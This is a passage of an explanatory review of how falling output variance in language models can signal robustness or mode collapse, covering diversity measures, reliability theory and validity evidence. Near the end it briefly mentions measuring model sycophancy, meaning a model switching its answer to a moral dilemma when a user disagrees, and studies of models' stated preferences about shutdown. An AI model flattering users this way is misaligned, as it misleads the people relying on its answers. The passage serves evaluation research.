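# Lower Output Variance in Language Models: Robustness or Mode Collapse

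## What varies in a model's answers, and why a fall in variance is ambiguous

A large language model produces text in response to a prompt, and it can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. Output variance is how much its answers, or the scores evaluators give them, differ. Developers often find that an intervention, meaning any deliberate change to a model or its instructions, lowers this variance. It may be further training or just a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

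Suppose a developer scores a model's answers on an honesty test from 0 to 10, and after an intervention the standard deviation of the scores falls from 2 points to 1, so their variance falls from 4 to 1. The model may have become more robust, meaning that it keeps its errors low and behaves the same when irrelevant details change, while still responding to the details that matter. Or it may have undergone mode collapse, meaning that its outputs have concentrated on a few answers although other valid answers exist. For example, a model that gave the same cautious disclaimer in every scenario would also produce a narrow range of scores.

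Whether lower variance is desirable depends first on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by how a model's answers should vary. Answers should converge for factual questions and safety rules, and diverge for brainstorming and the fair portrayal of different groups of people. Some questions need both. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should be consistent about safe doses and established facts, but it should also offer a range of treatments. Lower variance would improve the answer on doses but make it worse on treatments.

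### Sampling and temperature

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These steps define a probability distribution over whole answers, written p(y | x) for an answer y to a prompt x, and each answer is one draw from it. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that many studies take one answer per prompt, and so cannot separate the effect of the prompt from random variation in sampling.

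Temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most probable tokens. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1, their probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At T = 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

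Answers vary somewhat even with greedy decoding, because graphics processors run calculations in parallel and in batches, so the rounding differs from run to run. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated greedy runs of the same prompt differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases.

A developer can make answers vary less by turning down the temperature, without changing what the model has learned. Training can have the same effect less visibly. If it doubled every raw score, the effect on the answers would be the same as halving the temperature. A comparison before and after an intervention needs to use the same sampling settings, preferably the ones users encounter. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that temperature 0 gives near-perfect repeatability but may be the setting least representative of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

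### Stages of training

Interventions on the model itself usually happen during one of a few training stages. The order of these stages is easy to follow in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, during which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A shorter midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens focuses on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a further stage prepares the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little training as an assistant.

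In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but now it trains on prompts paired with good responses, which teach it to follow instructions. Preference tuning then trains the model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict those preferences and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a fixed rule decides the reward, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers most often connect a loss of variety with preference tuning, which concentrates probability on the answers that raters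 like best.

### Sources of variation

The honesty scores in the example could have differed for several reasons, and the halved spread doesn't show which sources of variation shrank. Sampling variance is the variation between the model's answers when the developer repeats the same scenario. Wording variance is the variation between its answers to different phrasings of a scenario that mean the same thing. Between-case variance is the variation between its average answers to separate scenarios. Some studies also ask the model to answer as a particular person would, or pool the answers of several models, and each of these adds further variation.

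*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which gives language models survey questions, measures these sources of variance separately. It computes one standard deviation over ten repeated samples, another over 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0, and a third over the average answers of different models. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid responses remain, the paper treats the spread as undefined, not zero. The same precaution matters for the honesty test, because an intervention that made the model decline the hardest scenarios would also narrow the spread of the remaining scores.

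Rewording a question tends to change a model's answers more than resampling with the same wording does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compares five attempts at a question in one wording with five attempts spread over five equivalent wordings, for 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Using five wordings raised the share of questions that a model got right at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, and lowered the share that it got right every time by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A developer who only repeats one prompt will therefore overestimate how reliably the model answers people who word their questions differently.

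More data reduces only some of these problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats cases, wordings and repetitions as random draws from larger pools, so averaging over more of them shrinks the error they cause. Temperature and the choice of model are fixed decisions, so a thousand more samples at temperature 0.7 give no information about temperature 0.2. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, states that its error intervals reflect the choice of its 225 short scenarios but not any effect of rephrasing.

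The main source of variance also depends on what the evaluator scores. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples per prompt. The prompt accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated sampling for 11 per cent. When the same responses were scored by the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4 per cent and repeated sampling for 34 per cent.

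A small response to rewording does not by itself show that a model is robust. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models, combining five personas with equivalent rewordings of each part of the prompt. Some of the smallest models gave nearly the same answers when certain parts were reworded. Schwager and colleagues think these models failed to process the text at all, because the persona, which should have changed their answers, also explained almost none of the variation.

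### What the common measures capture

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found roughly 80 measures of diversity in use under more than 100 names. It organises the field with three properties that the policy scholar Andrew Stirling drew from ecology and economics. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items fall into them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

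The table shows how these properties affect six measures when a model answers the same question ten times, with eight answers amounting to A and two to B. It also includes some similar splits. A scores 1 and B scores 0 unless stated otherwise. The distance between A and B is 1 where they are completely different and 0.5 where they are half alike.

| Ten answers | Variance of scores | Meaning clusters | Entropy (nats) | Effective answers | Mean distance | Vendi Score |
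|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 A, 2 B, wholly unlike | 0.16 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 1.65 |
| 8 A, 2 B, wholly unlike, both score 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 1.65 |
| 8 A, 2 B, half alike | 0.16 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
| 5 A, 5 B, wholly unlike | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 2.00 |

The variance of scores is the average squared distance from the mean score. Differences between answers affect it only if they change the scores, so it drops to zero in the third row although the answers have not changed. It also shrinks when scores cluster at the top of a scale, even if the answers differ widely.

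Counting meaning clusters, which are groups of answers that mean the same thing, doesn't show how evenly the answers are distributed. An 8-to-2 split and an even split both count as two clusters. Entropy accounts for this balance. It is defined as H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each cluster, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the 8-to-2 split, entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50 nats. Raising e to that power gives about 1.65 effective answers, meaning that the sample is as varied as one with 1.65 equally common answers. Ecologists use the same approach to count species, with a family of measures called Hill numbers.

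Entropy depends on what counts as the same answer. Ten equally likely paraphrases of one claim, treated as different strings, have an entropy of 2.30 nats and count as ten effective answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group, and takes the entropy over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that these all-or-nothing groups cannot represent answers that are related but not equivalent.

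Distance measures capture disparity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing similar texts close together, and the evaluator averages the distance over all pairs. In the 8-to-2 sample, 16 of the 45 pairs join an A to a B, so the average is 0.36 if those pairs have a distance of 1 and matching pairs have a distance of 0. The average rises more slowly as variety grows. In large samples where the distinct answers are equally common and completely different, it is 0.5 for two answers, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so losing half the answers can lower it only slightly.

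The Vendi Score, proposed by Friedman and Dieng in *The Vendi Score* (2022), avoids this flattening. The evaluator fills an n-by-n matrix with the similarity of every pair of answers, divides it by n, and finds its eigenvalues λ, which sum to one. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a score of v indicates as much diversity as v completely dissimilar samples would have. When the different answers are completely dissimilar, the score equals the effective number of answers, and when A and B are half alike, it falls from 1.65 to 1.50. Its weakness is that the evaluator has to choose the similarity function.

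That choice and the choice of measure can both change the conclusion. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, changing variety, balance or disparity one at a time. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did well on simulated data but was only about half as accurate at ordering collections of Wikipedia sentences. Its results improved with another embedding model. An embedding model built to capture style missed differences in meaning with every measure applied to it. The test collections were far larger than the handful of answers a developer usually samples, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for such small samples.

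In the honesty test, none of the six measures in the table can distinguish mostly honest answers from mostly dishonest ones. For example, ten answers have an entropy of 0.50 nats whether eight of them are honest or only two are.

### When wording and content move apart

Two texts can say the same thing in different words, so an intervention can raise one kind of diversity while lowering another. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on story writing. The tuned models used a wider vocabulary, but their sentence structures and meanings varied less. Raising the temperature also widened the vocabulary but had no consistent effect on how much the meanings varied. If diversity were measured only by counting distinct words, it would have appeared to increase in both cases.

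Computer code allows a stricter test, because running a program shows what it does. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, and counted two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input. Models trained with reinforcement learning wrote programs that looked more alike than those of models with supervised fine-tuning only. Lexical diversity was lower by 1.2 standard deviations, syntactic diversity by 2.4, and embedding distance, which evaluators commonly use as a stand-in for difference in meaning, by 2.3. Yet the share of programs that both ran and did something distinct was 2.5 standard deviations higher, largely because many more of the programs ran.

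The result also depends on whether an evaluator compares answers to the same prompt or to different prompts. Guo and colleagues took one output per prompt and measured diversity across prompts. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that preference tuning reduces diversity less across prompts than among repeated answers to the same prompt. A developer who collects one answer per scenario can therefore underestimate a loss of diversity that users notice when they ask for a second answer.

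## Reliability: which part of the variance fell

When a model's scores differ from one scenario to the next, some of the spread reflects real differences in how the model treats the scenarios, and some of it is chance. Psychologists have the same problem when they give tests to people. Their oldest solution, classical test theory, goes back to work by Charles Spearman in the early 1900s. It treats each observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

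X = T + E

The true score is the average that endless repetitions of the measurement would give, and the error is whatever pushed this one measurement above or below it. On the honesty test, a scenario's true score is the model's average over all the answers it might give to that scenario. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up to the total. Reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

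reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

In everyday speech, a reliable measurement is one with little noise. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls the amount of noise absolute reliability. Relative reliability is the share of total variance that comes from differences between people, and confusing the two leads to mistakes. In a reaction-time test where the noise has a variance of 30, relative reliability is 0.14 if differences between people have a variance of 5, but 0.87 if they have a variance of 200, even though the noise is the same.

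Evaluators can't observe true scores directly, so they estimate reliability by measuring twice. If the errors in the two runs are independent and have the same variance, the correlation between the runs equals the reliability, and their covariance equals the true variance.

Reliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. Spearman's attenuation formula gives the size of the effect for two measures x and y:

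observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A developer might want to know whether the honesty test predicts how honest the model is with real users in similar situations. If the test has a reliability of 0.50, its scores would correlate with honesty in real use at only about 0.71, even if the true correlation were perfect and the developer could measure honesty in real use without error.

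### Two interventions with the same total variance

Suppose scores on the honesty test start with a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 4. Intervention A cuts only the error variance, to 1. Intervention B cuts only the true variance, to 1.

| | True variance | Error variance | Total variance | Reliability | Highest correlation with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
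| After A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| After B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The total falls from 8 to 5 in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the spread of the scores can't tell A from B. After A, the model answers each scenario more consistently and still treats the scenarios differently. After B, its answers to any one scenario are as erratic as before, but its averages for the scenarios have moved closer together. Running the whole test twice separates the two, because the covariance between the runs stays at 4 under A and drops to 1 under B. (Estimates of variance are themselves noisy, so this takes more scenarios than comparing two averages does.)

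Total variance would also fall to 5 if a judge (a model that scores the answers) began to avoid the ends of the scale, moving every score 21 per cent closer to the mean. True and error variance would then each be 2.5, and reliability would stay at 0.50. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, warns that comparing noise in raw points favours measuring instruments that compress their scores.

A model can be highly reliable and still make mistakes, because any mistake that recurs in every repetition becomes part of the true score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the cheaper judge models, run at temperature 0, scored essays with a reliability of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single reading. Yet on three of four sets of essays, even the best judge was further from the reference scores than two trained human raters were from each other. More repetitions would make a biased score more precise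 without reducing the bias. Agreement between models doesn't rule out bias either. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of mathematics lessons, and their ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of human experts. Showing that a reliable score is also valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, requires other evidence.

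### Splitting the error

Classical test theory combines sampling variance, wording variance and differences between judges into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, gives each its own variance component, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. The theory also has components for interactions. There is a difference between judges when one is stricter than another on every scenario, and an interaction between scenario and judge when they disagree about which scenarios the model handled well. The interaction alters the ranking of the scenarios.

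To rank scenarios by the model's average honesty, a developer might use n_w wordings and n_j judges, with one answer for each combination. The reliability of the averages is then

σ²_case / (σ²_case + σ²_case×wording / n_w + σ²_case×judge / n_j + σ²_rest / (n_w n_j))

where σ²_rest covers sampling variance and everything else. Wording and judge have no terms of their own, because a wording that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking as it was. They would count as error if the developer wanted to know whether a score passes a fixed threshold, such as 8 out of 10.

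Reliability in the formula depends on how a developer repeats the test. Suppose the error variance of 4 in the example consists of 2 from the interaction with wording, 1 from the interaction with judges and 1 from the rest. With one wording, one judge and one answer, reliability is 4/8, or 0.50. Ten answers to the same wording, scored by the same judge, raise it only to 4/7.1, or 0.56. Ten answers spread over five wordings and two judges raise it to 4/5, or 0.80, which matches the improvement from intervention A without any change to the model. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same numbers of wordings, judges and answers on both sides.

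Noise from the judge alone can be large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models score responses to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between the questions accounted for 55.3 per cent of the variance, and the other 44.7 per cent came from a judge giving the same response different scores. The reliability of a single score was 0.77 for one judge and 0.58 for the other. A single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while competing responses differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average.

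Scores also vary with the model that does the judging. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts on several qualities, and on average only 34.4 per cent of the variation in a score came from differences between the texts. The rest came from some providers' models scoring consistently higher or lower than others, and from disagreements about particular texts.

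*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* breaks down the uncertainty in a benchmark's average score by source. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judge models classified 141 responses as safe or unsafe. Consistent differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7 per cent. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5 per cent by itself, but differences in how the judges responded to the wording accounted for 12.4 per cent. Random variation between repetitions was large for single responses but had almost no effect on the average. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions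 would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

These shares do not hold for other tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, the same paper attributes about 80 per cent of the variance of the average to the choice of questions and 2.7 per cent to the wording of the prompt. The 2.7 per cent excludes one prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many of its responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70 per cent.

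Caching can also hide error variance. Anand asked each judge to score every response three times, but the service that relayed the requests stored earlier replies and returned them again. In 99.8 per cent of cases the repeated judgement was an exact copy, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Anand noticed only because each reply carried an identifier. If sampling variance drops to nearly zero after an intervention, developers should rule out caching before attributing the drop to the model.

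### Naming the object of measurement

Reliability is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences in the thing being measured, so it is undefined until the evaluator specifies what that thing is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the evaluator wants to tell better responses from worse ones, so variance between questions is signal. For the average score on AILuminate or MMLU, differences between items are a source of error, because a different set of items would have given a different average.

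On the honesty test, the right choice depends on whether the model should respond differently across scenarios. If the scores measure how much doubt the model expresses, they should differ between scenarios about settled facts and scenarios about open questions. Between-case variance is then signal, and intervention B has destroyed most of it. If the scores instead measure whether the model avoids lying, and one rule should hold in every scenario, between-case variance consists of departures from that rule. B has removed most of them, even though reliability fell from 0.50 to 0.20. Intervention A would leave those departures in place and make them more predictable. The developer would still have to check the mean, since a model that lied in every scenario would also have little between-case variance.

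Sometimes the object of measurement is the model itself, and the evaluator wants to know whether a test can tell models apart. Anand collected 350,000 judgements of 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt, on questions from several benchmarks. With a single judge, reliability can never exceed

σ²_system / (σ²_system + σ²_system×judge)

however many questions the evaluator adds, because more questions do not cancel out a judge's preference for particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this limit was 0.60 when Anand treated nine judges as the pool from which the single judge came. It rose to 0.80 when the pool contained only the six current models. When judges instead chose the better of two responses, in a smaller experiment with questions from other sources, the limit was 0.986. However, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came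 first.

Studies of safety and of models' preferences have found that even less carries over from one instrument to another. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models in five prompt formats. Three models gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. Among the rest, 87.6 per cent of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4 per cent would survive a change of format. When Hung simulated data with no effect of format, the share that depended on the combination stayed below 36.5 per cent in 95 per cent of the simulations. The reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.348, and raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats. On four of the 15 outcomes, Hung found no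 variance between the models. The models may agree on those outcomes, or the noise may have been too large for the design to detect a difference.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether models keep their relative positions when the benchmark or the scaffold (the software that runs the model) changes. Across five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, reliability was 0.251. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8 per cent of the variance, so a model that looked comparatively safe on one benchmark often did not on another. With only five models, the 95 per cent interval for reliability ran from 0 to 0.879, too wide to establish whether reliability was low or high.

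The choice of cases affects reliability as much as the choice of object does. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items. KR-20 was 0.52 for the model's verdicts and also 0.52 for the correct verdicts, which were known because Zhu had built the answers. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72 per cent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when all the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. Psychometricians call this effect range restriction. If a developer replaced some scenarios with more similar ones between two tests, total variance and reliability would both fall, even if the model had not changed.

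### The reliability paradox

Psychology has a well-documented case in which reducing variance made measurements more dependable for one purpose and less dependable for another. In the Stroop task, people name or indicate the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. The effect is robust and appeared in every attempt when many laboratories repeated the experiment. Researchers assumed that the task would therefore also be a good measure of how people differ in self-control.

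Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested that assumption with seven well-known tasks. Three groups of 50, 62 and 42 students completed the tasks twice, about three weeks apart. All the usual effects appeared in the Stroop task and three other tasks of self-control, but the reliability of the main scores varied widely. In two groups, reliability was 0.60 and 0.66 for the slowing in the Stroop task, and 0.40 and 0.57 for the slowing in the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. It was only 0.22 for the tendency to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and large numbers with the right. The same students also completed an impulsivity questionnaire designed to tell people apart, and its reliability was between 0.70 and 0.91.

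Much of the explanation is that researchers compute these effects by subtracting each person's reaction time in the easy condition from their time in the hard condition, which removes differences in general speed. Hedge and colleagues found that the subtraction often cut total variance to a third or a quarter. In one group's flanker results, the typical measurement error was 24 and 32 milliseconds in the two conditions but 15 milliseconds in the difference between them. Reliability also fell, from 0.74 and 0.66 to 0.40, because the differences between people shrank even more than the error did. This is a real-world counterpart of intervention B, except that the error fell as well.

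Experimenters welcome that loss of variance. They test whether an effect exists by dividing its average size by its standard error, which grows with the total spread, so an effect that is nearly the same in everyone is the easiest to detect. Experimenters have therefore tended to keep tasks that produce uniform effects. Those tasks are poorly suited to ranking people, because ranking requires people to differ. This does not make the scores invalid. *Are we capturing individual differences?*, a study of tasks that measure social abilities, stresses that reliability is a property of the sample tested and that researchers should measure it afresh in each study.

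Low reliability also weakens correlations between tasks, as the attenuation formula predicts. Hedge and colleagues found that two tests of the ability to hold back a response correlated at 0.52, and at 0.90 after correcting for the unreliability of both. They warn that such corrected figures are rough estimates.

Two replies appear to disagree about whether low reliability also matters for comparisons between groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, argue that it does. They calculate that the observed difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is the true difference multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Krajcsi holds that the paradox is only apparent, because reliability has no direct effect on comparisons of averages. Those comparisons depend on the sum of true and error variance, whereas reliability depends on their ratio,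 and the sum doesn't determine the ratio.

Interventions A and B show that the two positions are compatible. If two groups of scenarios each have the variances in the table and their average honesty scores differ by 2 points, the difference is 0.71 observed standard deviations before the intervention. It is 0.89 after either A or B, even though reliability is 0.80 after A and 0.20 after B. This supports Krajcsi. But an intervention that makes scores more similar across scenarios may also narrow the gap between the groups. If the gap shrinks to 1 point under B, in proportion to the true standard deviation, it falls to 0.45 observed standard deviations. Karvelis and Diaconescu assume that group differences scale with the true spread in this way. The disagreement is about what stays fixed when variance falls, which a developer can check by looking at the raw difference between the averages.

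Likewise, if several developers adopt similar safety training and their models converge, a safety benchmark will rank the models less reliably, even though each may behave more consistently than before. Its scores will also correlate less with any other measure, so it may appear to no longer predict anything. Anand's data show such a loss on questions selected because systems answered them differently. Differences between systems made up 16.6 per cent of the variance in scores, but only 1.9 per cent among ten of the most advanced current models. To tell whether models have become erratic, an evaluator needs the error variance in the units of the test, because the reliability coefficient also falls when models become more alike.

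### Falls caused by the scale

A rating scale has ends, and scores near an end have little room to vary. For any score x on a scale from a to b, the product (b − x)(x − a) is zero or more. Taking the average over all scores and rearranging gives an upper limit on the variance for a given mean m:

variance ≤ (b − m)(m − a)

On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance can be as high as 4 when the mean is 3, but no higher than 0.76 when the mean is 4.8. It reaches these limits only if every score is either 1 or 5. In the original honesty test example, scored from 0 to 10, the variance fell from 4 to 1. The limit would force it down to 1 only if the mean rose to about 9.9. But real scores usually bunch up well before the mean gets that high, because few answers receive the lowest mark. A high mean is therefore a warning sign even when the variance is well below the limit.

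*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports variances for five models on MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10. Qwen averaged 7.13 with a total variance of 4.23, while Claude averaged 8.61 with a total variance of 1.65. The highest variance the scale allows is about 40 per cent lower at Claude's average than at Qwen's, but Claude's actual variance was 61 per cent lower, and both models were far below the limit. The scale therefore doesn't force a gap this large, although judges who give most good answers an 8 or a 9 could produce it. Differences between questions made up 36 per cent of Qwen's variance but only 24 per cent of Claude's smaller total, so an evaluator could learn less from Claude's scores about which questions it handled worse.

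When each answer either passes or fails, the mean determines the variance. If a proportion p of answers pass, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half of them pass and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. About 94 per cent of the items in the AILuminate analysis were safe, which gives a variance of 0.056. If an intervention raised that share to 99 per cent, the variance would fall by 82 per cent, to 0.010, but this drop would provide no information beyond the change in the average.

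Models with the same pass rate can still differ in how their variance splits between cases and repetitions. A model that passes half the time overall has a variance of 0.25. If it passes every time in half the cases and never in the others, all of that variance lies between cases, so the model is predictable and its reliability is 1. If it passes half the time in each case, all of it is sampling variance across repetitions, so the model is erratic and its reliability is 0.

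*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) reports a low variance that may have come from the scoring itself. The study tested 5W3H prompts, which spell out a request under eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much and how it should feel. Peng works for a company that develops software for writing these prompts. Three models carried out 60 writing tasks in Chinese, English and Japanese. Each task came as a plain request and as three kinds of 5W3H prompt: raw computer-readable data, a version that a person had filled in and set out in ordinary language, and a version that an AI tool had expanded from the plain request. A judge model scored the 2,160 outputs from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and Peng measured how far the three models' scores for the same task differed.

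In Chinese, the plain requests gave the most consistent scores, with a standard deviation between models of 0.16, compared with 0.45 to 0.74 for the structured prompts. Peng calls this low variance "an artifact, not a strength". The judge scored outputs partly on whether they obeyed explicit constraints, and plain requests contain hardly any, so all three models scored close to the maximum, with a mean of 4.84. When the judge rated how well each output matched the user's likely intention, the standard deviation for the plain requests rose to 0.66, above the 0.45 for the hand-made structured prompts.

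The limits of the scale explain only part of the gap. The highest possible variance is 0.62 at a mean of 4.84, and 1.67 at the hand-made prompts' mean of 4.53. That difference is less than threefold, but the variance between models differed about eightfold. Temperature doesn't explain the gap either, because Peng ran the plain requests at 0.7 and the structured ones at 0, which should have made the plain requests more variable. The missing constraints remain a plausible cause, but the study did not test them separately. The judge was also the same model that wrote some of the outputs and expanded some of the prompts.

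The explanation fits the other languages less well. In Japanese, the plain requests also had the lowest variance in overall scores, but their variance was still the lowest when the judge rated the match with the user's intention. In English, the plain requests' overall scores varied more than those from two of the three structured formats. The raw-data prompts had the most consistent English scores, but their average of 2.32 was the lowest in the study.

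## Validity: when stable answers do not predict behaviour

A reliable honesty score reflects real differences, but they may not be differences in honesty. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score. Lin stresses that it is a property of the interpretation, not of the test. So even if psychologists have validated a questionnaire on people, interpreting a language model's answers to it requires new evidence.

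Lin's dual-validity framework combines psychometrics, the study of what scores mean, with causal inference, the study of whether an intervention produced a change. Both bear on a fall in variance. Stronger claims require more evidence. A developer who uses a model to sort texts mainly has to show that it sorts them accurately. A claim that the model is honest needs evidence that the scores measure honesty, and a claim that the model simulates people needs a comparison with human data as well. Causal inferences can also go wrong. The provider may have updated the model between the two rounds of testing, for example, or the developer may have treated 1,000 answers from one model as answers from 1,000 independent people, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

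### Kinds of validity evidence

Psychometricians recognise five sources of evidence about what a score means. For the honesty test, evidence about content would show that the scenarios cover the main ways a model could mislead someone. Evidence about response processes would show that high scores come from honest answering and not, for instance, from having seen the test items in training. Evidence about internal structure would show that related items produce related scores. The other two sources are how the scores relate to other variables and the consequences of using them.

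Evidence from a test's relations to other variables can be convergent, discriminant or predictive. Convergent evidence is a correlation with other measures of the same or a related quality, such as an honesty test in a different format. Discriminant evidence is little or no correlation with things the test should not measure, such as the length or politeness of an answer. Predictive evidence is a correlation with later behaviour, such as how often the model misleads users in ordinary conversations. Convergent evidence is not enough by itself, since two honesty tests could agree only because both reward cautious wording.

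### Perfect stability without information

Someone who ticks "agree" next to every statement in a personality questionnaire will get the same score every time, so the variance across repetitions will be zero. But they would get that score whether they were outgoing or shy, so it carries no information about their personality.

A reliability coefficient can miss this problem. Suppose a second person always ticks "disagree", worth 2 points, and agreeing with any statement counts towards extraversion. The two people score 4 and 2 every time. All the variance is between them and none is error, so reliability is a perfect 1, even though the scores reflect only a habit of ticking the same box. Test designers guard against this by wording half the statements the opposite way and reversing their scores, so a 4 becomes a 2 and a 2 becomes a 4. Both people then average 3, and the apparent difference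 in extraversion disappears.

Some language models give much the same answer to questionnaire items that contradict each other. Lin cites research in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". *ActTraitBench* (2026) notes that Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently questionnaire items are answered, can be misleading when models answer this way.

### The Personality Illusion

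Researchers give personality questionnaires to language models partly hoping to predict what the models will do. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, assume that models acquire traits, metaphorically speaking, from the texts they train on, and that these traits could influence their outputs. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether this influence shows up in behaviour.

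Han and colleagues first compared six small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They ran each item three times at every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures, which gave 27 outputs per item. They then compared the spread of the scores with Levene's test, which is based on how far scores lie from their group's median. The tuned models' scores varied significantly less on self-regulation and on every Big Five trait except agreeableness.

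The size of the drop is less clear. The paper's text reports 40.0 per cent for the Big Five and 45.1 per cent for self-regulation, but a figure caption gives 60 to 66 per cent across traits. The caption refers to the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, so the two sets of numbers may come from different measures of spread. The source of the drop is also uncertain. Variation among the 27 outputs comes from temperature and system prompt as well as sampling, and the test compares groups of six models, so part of the drop may come from the tuned models becoming more like one another.

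The tuned models' answers were also more coherent. Their self-regulation scores rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, mostly as in people, whereas the base models showed only some of these links. A developer who saw only the lower variance and these correlations might conclude that tuning had given the models stable personalities.

Han and colleagues then gave behavioural tasks to 12 tuned models, the six small ones and six larger ones. They measured risk-taking by asking how many of 32 cards a model would turn over when most cards earned points and some lost them. They measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading that the user disagreed. Other tasks measured social stereotyping and tested whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same when it reviewed an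 answer.

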